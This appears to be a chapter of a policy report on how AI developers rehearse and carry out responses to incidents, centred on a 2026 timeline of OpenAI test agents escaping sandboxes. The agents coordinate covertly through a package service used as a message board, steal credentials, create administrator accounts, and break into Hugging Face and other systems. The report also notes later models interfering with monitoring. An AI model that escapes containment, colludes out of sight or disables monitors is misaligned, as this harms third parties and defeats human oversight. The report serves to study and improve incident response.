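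AWS's support centre failed in a different way. It switched to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for a supporting system failing to respond. But that system returned incorrect data, which blocked legitimate customers from reporting problems. Like the false valve indicator at Halden, this failure is a reason for drills to include misleading data as well as missing data.

Live fault injection is probably the best way to validate the technical steps of a response, at least for faults that a company can cause safely. It provides weaker evidence about how people will perform. When Chaos Monkey and the drain tests go well, staff have little to do, and the limits on damage remove much of the fear of making an expensive mistake. Google's practice of excluding key staff and Cloudflare's access drill test people better, though each takes far more effort to repeat.

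An AI developer could start by testing its stop command. An agent that launches thousands of jobs might overload a control plane much as OpenAI's monitoring program did, and the on-call engineer could not then stop it in the usual way. Organisers can reproduce this on a small, isolated cluster by overloading the control plane and asking the engineer to stop a harmless agent, with someone beside the machines ready to cut the power if she fails. If she cannot access the control plane, the company needs a second route with its own login and network connection. If she can access it, the organisers should repeat the drill on larger clusters, because OpenAI's fault did not appear on small ones.

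## What AI developers and governments have rehearsed

Frontier AI developers run clusters much like the ones Google and Facebook have been breaking on purpose for years, so they could use the same methods. There is little public evidence that they have, and most of it comes from two government tabletop exercises, promises in company policies, a questionnaire that three developers answered, and a news report about planning for a catastrophe.

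### The US government's tabletop exercises

On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure in the United States, held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. In its press release, CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with private companies. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, led the session. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Scale AI, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

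The participants had four hours for three modules and the opening and closing remarks. If 50 people share four hours equally, each can speak for less than five minutes. That is enough time to learn whom to call at another organisation, but not to work through a response in detail.

CISA announced the general subject, a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, but not the details of the modules. It later posted scenarios from the series for other organisations to use. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives, which were to find out what information companies and agencies could share, how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and where everyone's plans needed improvement.

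Part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the agency was establishing a lexicon with AI companies that were new to this kind of cooperation. A developer that calls the FBI will lose time if the two sides mean different things by "AI incident".

CISA was also using the exercise to help write a plan, the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. The organisers of Hurricane Pam had used their exercise the same way, but ran out of time before anyone could test the plan. CISA held a second tabletop exercise, where AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tried out a draft of the playbook. It published the final version in January 2025. In April 2025 its website still listed only these two exercises.

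A session like this could test part of the notification step for the Sunday-night alert about the coding agent. It might reveal that the developer and CISA each expect the other to warn the owner of the probed network. It could not show whether the alert reaches the engineer, whether anyone will approve a pause, or whether the stop command works.

The published descriptions also treat AI systems mainly as targets. An executive from the security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, spoke of simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". A developer has every reason to ask the government for help when its system is attacked, but if its own agent is attacking somebody else, it would be reporting its own conduct to the FBI, and its lawyers may want to wait. Exercises in which the developer is the victim give it no practice at deciding whether to report such an attack right away.

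Nobody outside the exercises can tell how well the participants did. CISA issued its press release the next day with enthusiastic statements from ten company executives, none of whom mentioned a fault. Press releases are usually positive, and a playbook can reflect lessons without listing them. But without an after-action report, other organisations can't learn which steps caused trouble.

### OpenAI's safety drills

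In December 2023, OpenAI made a more demanding commitment in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The framework put the Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, in charge of managing "safety drills". The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, would call for these drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

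OpenAI gave two good reasons for drills. It wanted staff to practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies until they had "muscle memory", and it wanted to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". Companies rarely admit in writing that their own commercial interests could undermine an emergency response. A drill might test for this by asking an executive to pause a training run in the week before a product launch.

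OpenAI did not specify what kind of exercise a safety drill would be, so an annual meeting might have been enough. In its own example of an urgent case, researchers discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that a future version will reach a critical level of cyber risk within six months. The Safety Advisory Group then uses a fast-track procedure, and the chief executive approves its recommendations. Rehearsing this case would test the chain of approval but put participants under little time pressure.

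At the minimum rate of one drill a year, OpenAI would also have needed four years to record four passes, and four passes would still have ruled out very little.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and turn to continuous red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI called this approach more durable. Neither version of the framework reports whether the company ever held a drill.

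OpenAI had a reasonable argument, because frequent testing is clearly better for software. A red team can attack a safeguard thousands of times and start again whenever the company trains a new model, while the results of an annual drill may be out of date within months. Some of the tests suggested in OpenAI's 2025 framework also come close to a drill. Testers could impersonate a misbehaving agent to see whether the monitoring system catches it, and researchers could study whether staff understand a warning and act on it before significant harm occurs. But OpenAI offers these as examples and does not commit to running them.

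Red-teaming mostly tests whether safeguards hold, whereas a drill begins after they have failed. A red team that gets an agent out of its sandbox has found a flaw that engineers can fix. The company still doesn't know who would have answered the alert, or whether that person would have had the authority to stop the agent. It could learn this from the same test by letting the alert reach the on-call engineer without telling her that a red team had caused it.

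OpenAI has since continued to rely on red-teaming. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again. The announcement includes plans for continuous tests against simulated attacks, but no drills. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had teams of its strongest models trying to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, which is a severe test of the sandbox. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* reports that in the same month OpenAI introduced a system that can end a research job and block its further requests. The company would need a drill to find out how quickly its staff turn to this system when the automatic checks miss something.

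Anthropic made a more specific promise in October 2024. In a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it has since replaced, it promised to prepare procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. Naming the incidents makes such a promise easier to check, because someone can ask when the company last rehearsed a pause, whereas almost any exercise could count toward a promise to run "safety drills."

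### What three developers told a survey

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected survey answers from three developers about their safety practices. The institute asked which parts of an emergency response they had in place. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked items from a list, while OpenAI chose "Other" and wrote its own answer.

| Part of an emergency response | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
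|---|---|---|---|
| Can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Reported a real rollback, without giving a time |
| Can restrict a model's capabilities worldwide, and tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Claimed the ability, but described no test |
| Held a full live drill in the past year | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not mentioned |
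| Has a written plan with triggers, a named commander and a round-the-clock rota | Yes | Not ticked | Described formal plans, response leads and on-call rotas |
| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies | Yes | Not ticked | Not mentioned |

None of the three companies claimed to have held a full live drill. An unticked box is fairly good evidence that a company had not held one, since companies have a strong incentive to tick boxes in a safety survey. OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, because it described its arrangements in general terms and may have left something out.

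The positive answers need more caution because they are the companies' own statements, and the survey did not ask how the companies had carried out their tests. A developer could truthfully tick the first box after restoring an old model on a quiet afternoon with the right engineers in the room. The American health departments described earlier show that such statements can differ greatly from test results.

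Even a well-tested rollback works only when a new version of a deployed model has a fault that the old version lacks. It does little about stolen weights or an agent whose older version has the same tendency. The 12-hour time limit is also generous. On Sunday night, the coding agent had been probing another network for six minutes when the alert came, and a 12-hour limit would let it continue for hours more.

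OpenAI's example is stronger evidence in one respect, because the company had used its rollback on a real problem, which tests a mechanism better than most rehearsals do. It had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model overly flattering. But a flattering model does not spread or hide the fault, and OpenAI did not have to find out what the model had done to anyone else's computers.

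In the survey, xAI reported three full-time staff working on AI safety and one on product safety, which gives a rough idea of how few people may be available. Four people working 40 hours each cover 160 of the 168 hours in a week, so this group could not keep one person on duty around the clock. Other engineers can cover shifts, and xAI may have hired more safety staff since. But if the person on call at night comes from another team, an exercise has to include that person, because a drill with only the safety specialists would not test the person who would have to respond.

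### Planning for the political aftermath

In October 2026 Axios reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to the article, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), the executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The cause might be a swarm of agents that escapes from an internal test, or a criminal who finds a new use for a released model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

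An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The company added that it does not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

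The spokesperson's description fits a tabletop exercise, and passing one would add little confidence in the plan. "Work through" could mean more than talking, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone stops a running model, how often the exercises take place, or what it has learned from them.

Most of the planning Axios described has little to do with stopping an incident. According to Ya Libnan's copy of the article, the companies are concentrating on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing at present, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Such planning is ordinary for a company, and the country may benefit if legislators understand the technology before they vote on it. But the planning assumes that the disaster has happened, and rehearsing a briefing for senators doesn't show executives how long their engineers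 would need to stop an escaped agent.

Political exercises and technical drills involve some of the same people, which is a reason to combine them occasionally. In a real catastrophe, the executive whose approval the engineers need may already be on the phone with officials in Washington. Manchester's duty officer became hard to reach for much the same reason. Neither a political exercise without engineers nor a technical drill in which the executive has nothing else to do would reveal this conflict.

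A developer would also have to correct any false reports about an incident while its engineers were still establishing what had happened. For example, Axios mentioned a hacker from China who allegedly used several AI tools to steal data from customers of South Korean banks. Digital Trends retold this as a story about rogue AI agents hitting two banks.

Axios mentioned a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI systems. The proposal has support in both parties and from some companies, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Models whose weights anyone can download would be especially hard to turn off. A drill can test the narrower question of whether a developer can turn off its own models, how long this takes, and which of its customers' services stop working as a result.

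### What the law asks for

Legislators have concentrated on reporting, and the shortest deadline described earlier is California's 24 hours for the most urgent incidents. California also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to rehearse the response.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the baseline requirements in California and the EU. The framework outlines an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A report of a possible incident can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it is an incident and how severe it is, and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company works out whether it has to tell the authorities. Afterwards it may hold a retrospective "if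 needed".

The framework does not commit OpenAI to exercising this plan. It provides for red-teaming and outside audits of security, and for a yearly assessment of the framework itself, but reviewing a document will not reveal, for example, that a stop command hangs. Presumably OpenAI's lawyers did not think either set of rules required the company to promise exercises in public. Its spokesperson described some exercises five months later, so the lack of a public commitment does not mean the company holds none.

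Drills should include the reporting deadlines, because OpenAI's procedure could be too slow for the shortest one, which is 24 hours. OpenAI plans to gather the information for its report from the investigation and remediation of the incident, but the investigation may have barely started by then. Suppose the Sunday agent had reached a hospital's network, and the company realised at 09:00 that patients were in danger. If its lawyers count from the alert at 02:40, more than six of their 24 hours have gone. An exercise that includes the lawyers would show whether they know which time to count from, and whether they are willing to send a report that leaves some questions unanswered.

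Legal duties are also a poor guide to what a company should practise. In its framework, OpenAI defines the risks it has to manage partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An agent that probes a stranger's network for six minutes falls far below that scale. OpenAI's internal plan is sensibly broader than the reporting rules, since small incidents give staff regular practice.

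The rules have at least given companies a reason to work on notification. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their written policies for informing an outside authority if a model tested as too dangerous to release. OpenAI and xAI said they had none, while Zhipu AI said it would tell a regulator.

### Calls for tested response plans

Several researchers think the response phase has been neglected. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, argues that extensive work covers preventing a loss of control over AI, but very little covers what to do once a system is operating outside human control. His framework separates response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, from resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that a loss of control does less damage. A developer can rehearse much of the response,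 while resilience depends more on governments and on the companies that run power grids and networks.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) borrows from disaster management to define an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This threshold matches the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan and is consistent with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Governments already know which officials act when a disaster reaches that tier, which is useful for exercises. However, an exercise set at the top of the scale skips the early hours, when a developer might still have contained the problem.

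*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, pays more attention to milder incidents. It places 12 scenarios on a spectrum with three degrees of severity. The mildest is "deviation", in which a system causes harm or inconvenience that is not severe or persistent enough for the next degree. The Sunday agent would start there. Responders at 02:40 cannot know whether it will stay there, so a good scenario would let the incident get worse if they wait. A scenario that opens with a catastrophe does not test this judgement, which is the hardest one they have to make.

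*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series of RAND exercises about the "day after" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their scenario, a robot insurgency, is far from anything an on-call engineer will face soon. But they published an after-action report, which neither CISA nor the developers have done for the exercises described here.

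Brian Jackson, whose work on response reliability is discussed earlier, suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economic life, and that the value of AI to a country depends on the benefits left after subtracting the costs of those incidents. If he is right, developers will soon have many real responses to compare with their drills. They will also need to practise handling a new incident while responders are still recovering from the last one.

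### Why companies may keep their results private

A developer that has run a hard drill may have good reasons not to publish the result, most obviously security. A report explaining that the stop command fails when the control plane is overloaded would help an attacker, and perhaps a later model trained on it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes about its safety tests to protect safety or intellectual property.

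Lawyers will object to written findings because they show that the company knew about a fault. Such a record looks bad if the fault is still there when people die, as Greater Manchester Police learned. Warning investors about danger in general protects a company, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic devoted nearly a third of the prospectus for its share offering to existential risks to humanity. Disclosing a specific failure, such as a night shift taking 50 minutes to stop an agent, is much less comfortable.

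A better argument for privacy is that publicity could make the exercises worse. Managers who know outsiders will read the results have a reason to choose a milder scenario or announce the date in advance. Google's disaster tests depend on teams being willing to admit that their service would fail, and teams might be less willing if the admission appeared in a newspaper.

None of this justifies complete secrecy. Google and Cloudflare have both described embarrassing failures, usually after fixing them, without giving attackers much useful information. An AI developer could do the same, or give the full findings to an outside auditor and publish only the basic facts: when the exercise took place, whether responders knew about it in advance, which steps they actually carried out, how long these took, and how many corrections are overdue. Readers could then at least distinguish a discussion about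 Congress from a night-time test of the stop command.

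## How response plans held up in the 2026 agent incidents

Because AI developers have published so little about their exercises, the best public evidence on how their response plans perform comes from real incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) gives times to the minute for much of what the agents and the responders did. The incident was a more realistic test than an exercise because nobody chose a mild scenario or warned the staff. But it is only one case, and OpenAI, whose own response was being tested, wrote most of the record.

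### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents were working on training tasks and evaluations, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Many were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. In May they began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, which in effect became a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe what the team did next. On 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

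On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan for open ports on the research network, similar to the probing in the Sunday-night example. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

That advice is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, where signs of hacking are normal and an alert that would alarm a bank might look routine. But the agents should have been working in isolated sandboxes, and the responders had just found them using a shared service to get around the network. The word "advised" also leaves it unclear who had the authority to decide, or whether anyone thought they needed to use it.

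Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident, which is fast for a compromised server. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

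Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The responders had repaired the service and then given the same models access to it. According to OpenAI, the agents that created the next message board had trained while the first one existed. Rebuilding the service removed the intruder's accounts but did not change the models' tendency to look for a way out.

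Press coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these early signs, which are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its responders handled in those weeks. If the alert on 27 June was one of hundreds from evaluations that imitate hacking, most responders would probably have dismissed it too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour, which "was not that hidden." OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), that they *should* have.

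The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse than the advice on 27 June. By 7 July the responders had confirmed a serious compromise, and asking whether the agents would try again did not require hindsight. But the people who decided on the restart lacked two pieces of information that colleagues already had, one from late May and one from 27 June. An exercise that begins with a single clear alert would not test whether a company can combine information held by different people.

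### From the alert to the last copy

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's responders got involved again only because the agents had returned to the company's own network.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The agents kept working while the responders investigated:

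- At 14:43 the agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the underlying machines.
- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37 responders began stopping the evaluation runs, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agent created it. OpenAI's narrative dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events puts the first attempt to stop the runs on the evening of 19 July. OpenAI does not say how staff spent the five-and-a-half-hour delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were working out what was happening, seeking permission or trying to make a stop command work.

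The stolen secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool. Still, the theft exposed a dependency like those in the Facebook outage. An agent able to switch off the tool might have left the responders without reliable information.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 folders of packages that had served as message boards. They then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) on the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, four days later, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, so the list of copies had still been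 incomplete.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff did | Interval | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | 32 days until the alert on 27 June | Escalation, or recognising that this was an incident |
| 27 June | Traced the alert and advised against stopping the run | 14 days until the Hugging Face break-in | Decision |
| 5–7 July | Rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations | 4 days until the break-in | Recognition that the models were part of the problem |
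| 11–13 July | Did not notice the break-in | 8 days from the first stolen secrets to the next alert | Recognition |
| 19 July | Investigated the alert and began stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognition, decision or containment |
| 25 July | Stopped all work on the main model | 6 days after the alert; another copy found on 29 July | Containment |

No single step explains this record. A faster stop command would have helped on 19 July but not on 27 June, when nobody wanted to use it.

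### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It announced the incident on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and called to warn the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service, but OpenAI does not say when. If the investigators had it by 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier, provided that the people on the call had the evidence. A response plan should therefore specify how an outsider's question reaches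 the investigators, even when the caller appears to be a victim.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement that his company was grateful for the collaboration (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*).

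Safeguards on commercial AI models reportedly got in the way of Hugging Face's forensic work, which its investigators hadn't expected, so they used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The safeguards may have interfered because forensic analysts have to show a model the attacker's commands, and these can look like a request for help with an attack. A company that plans to investigate incidents with an AI assistant can test for this problem beforehand by giving the assistant logs from an old attack.

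### Intrusions that took weeks to find

OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic started a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported on Anthropic's 30 July disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

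The earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, during which Anthropic could not use the rest of its plan to contain or report it. The review also found incidents that Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed, which suggests that developers should search old logs regularly instead of waiting until a competitor reports a problem.

In another OpenAI case, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June and opened public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

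| Intrusion | From first access to discovery | From discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's earliest case | At least 12 weeks | Public disclosure within a week of the review's start |
| Australian Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days |

The 30-day delay is the clearest failure of notification in these cases. It is ten times the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act allows, although the act might not cover an incident this small. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects, and that its review will take months. The staff who wrote to Australia may therefore have had many similar letters to write. An exercise with only one victim would not show whether a company can handle many notifications at once.

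### OpenAI's revised plan

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the July incident. In August it announced the addition of a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the model's developers intend.

Much of the protocol addresses failures in the timeline. Severity triggers will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a trigger would have applied to what the team saw in late May. The protocol will also name the teams that must take part in a response and set out who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify an affected organisation or approve a restart. If these decision rights had existed in July, someone would have had to take responsibility for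 resuming the evaluations on the 7th.

The most concrete change is a time limit. OpenAI's monitors now examine what agents do and, where available, their written reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page the responders at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

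According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring requirement covers tool use during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. For the Astra models, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

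On 27 June the run continued because nobody had concluded that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert stops when responders are unsure, and continues only if somebody can show that the alert is wrong.

A simple calculation shows when this default makes sense. Suppose an alert is real with probability *p*. Pausing for a false alarm costs *C*, and letting a real incident continue costs *L*. On average, pausing wastes (1 − *p*)*C* and continuing loses *pL*, so pausing is cheaper when

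*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a real incident would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, responders should stop the run whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. These figures are invented, but a responder who is still unsure after half an hour will usually put the chance above 5%.

If the rule had been in place on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule depends on people correctly judging whether an alert is false. Someone who has handled a dozen false alarms that week may dismiss a real one too easily, and the time limit doesn't prevent this. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

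In August, OpenAI was still building tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. It told members of Congress in a 2 September letter that it wanted monitors to eventually shut down serious cases automatically, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

### A replay of the July incident

OpenAI also said in August that the new monitoring would have paged its security team in July, more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it gave more detail after replaying the agents' recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach.

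The monitors were not running on the July evaluations, so it is believable that they would have noticed something had they been running. The replay of the incident is still weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI acknowledges that it used findings from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an incident should do well on a recording of it, but a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to spot. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

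The timing also depends on which event counts as the escape. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier was the night of 9 July, when, according to the technical report, an agent broke out of its sandbox and got around the network controls. Other agents had reached the internet almost two days before that breakout, and on the morning of 9 July they had run their own code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. If OpenAI counted from the night of 9 July, the alert would have come in time for Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer.

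According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI also believes that staff who were warned this early could have stopped the agents before they got into any other company's systems. The replay provides evidence only about whether an alert would have arrived, because nobody had to wake up, decide whether the alert was real or stop other people's work. On 27 June, responders received a real alert and correctly traced it to the evaluation, but the run continued.

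### The first real trial, on 20 September

About a month after OpenAI publicly described the 30-minute rule, another agent escaped during a training run. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But the run continued until someone stopped it manually, about two and a half hours after the escape (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

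If the alert belonged to the most severe class, the responders should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the escape. They paused it well over an hour and a half after that deadline.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert that led to a stop | 11.5 days, counted from 8 July | 15 minutes |
| From that alert to stopping the activity | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began | Roughly 2¼ to 2½ hours |

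Detection was about 1,100 times faster in September than in July, but the time from the alert to a stop fell by only a little more than half. The comparison is inexact because responders faced a much larger break-in in July, but the gap between the two improvements is still large. OpenAI had greatly improved its monitors, and most of the remaining delay came after a person had started to review the alert.

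OpenAI said it had expected the run to stop automatically, and that when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped," as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A reviewer could easily assume that a run still going after an alert was not very serious. The reactor crews at Halden made a similar mistake when they took missing radiation readings as evidence that there was no leak. An automatic stop that sometimes fails can therefore make people slower to act than they would be if they knew they had to stop the run themselves.

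OpenAI found other problems when it looked for similar cases. Mediafax reports that the monitors had not given all of them the expected severity, and that some alerts had been misread. An agent's failure to find the information it was looking for was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not reached an outside service, even though its requests had gone out. Under the 30-minute rule, such a mistake could allow a run to continue because someone had judged a true alert to be false.

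The four alerts described here (27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September) all fell on a weekend. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. It may still be a coincidence, because anyone who looks through enough details will find an odd pattern, and OpenAI has not published its other alerts. But the dates are a good reason to distrust results from weekday drills.

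OpenAI restarted much more cautiously than it had in July. The Tribune reports that it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. In July, it had restarted evaluations within about two days of the rebuild. The model involved in the September incident will not return to training. OpenAI also added a second, independent block on the route the agent had used and revised its procedures for intervening.

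### Changes since September

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, the system mentioned earlier for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Every research job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, which then refuses all further requests from that job. This doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, it denies every request, so an agent could not keep working by crashing it.

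OpenAI says that a job stops making progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. This handles one part of containment well, but it would have done little to shorten the delay in September unless the instruction had been sent automatically. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes the same point about the time needed to decide, and adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs stopped, or the number of false alarms that led to a stop.

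Cutting off a model's output also leaves in place whatever the agent has already set up. In July the agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Control Room could have stopped the agents from writing more commands, but responders would still have had to find that program and remove it.

Detection also has new problems. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports two cases in October in which OpenAI's models interfered with monitoring while doing other work. According to the report, OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating or stop it automatically.

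No published account describes how Control Room has performed in a serious incident since November. The September incident is therefore still the best available evidence of how OpenAI's staff respond under the new rules, although it predates the new stop mechanism.

### No record of earlier drills

None of these accounts shows that OpenAI or Anthropic had practiced its response plan for an escaped agent before the incidents. OpenAI refers to its existing plan several times in the technical report without mentioning a drill. Both companies had already written drills or exercises into their policies, and either may have held some privately.

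Most of the response plans themselves are private. Blasting News' *Frontier AI* (2026) describes a review by Guidelight AI Standards, published on 22 August, of what developers disclose about containing a model that escapes control. OpenAI scored three out of five, partly because it had shown that it could stop selected work after an incident. The reviewers found no public containment plan from Anthropic or Meta. Blasting News is a weak source, but its account is consistent with how little the companies have published.

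Outsiders also have limited ways to check OpenAI's account of its response. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, not the responders' conduct. Thirty-one members of Congress asked for internal logs, but OpenAI did not hand them over, according to Digital Trends.

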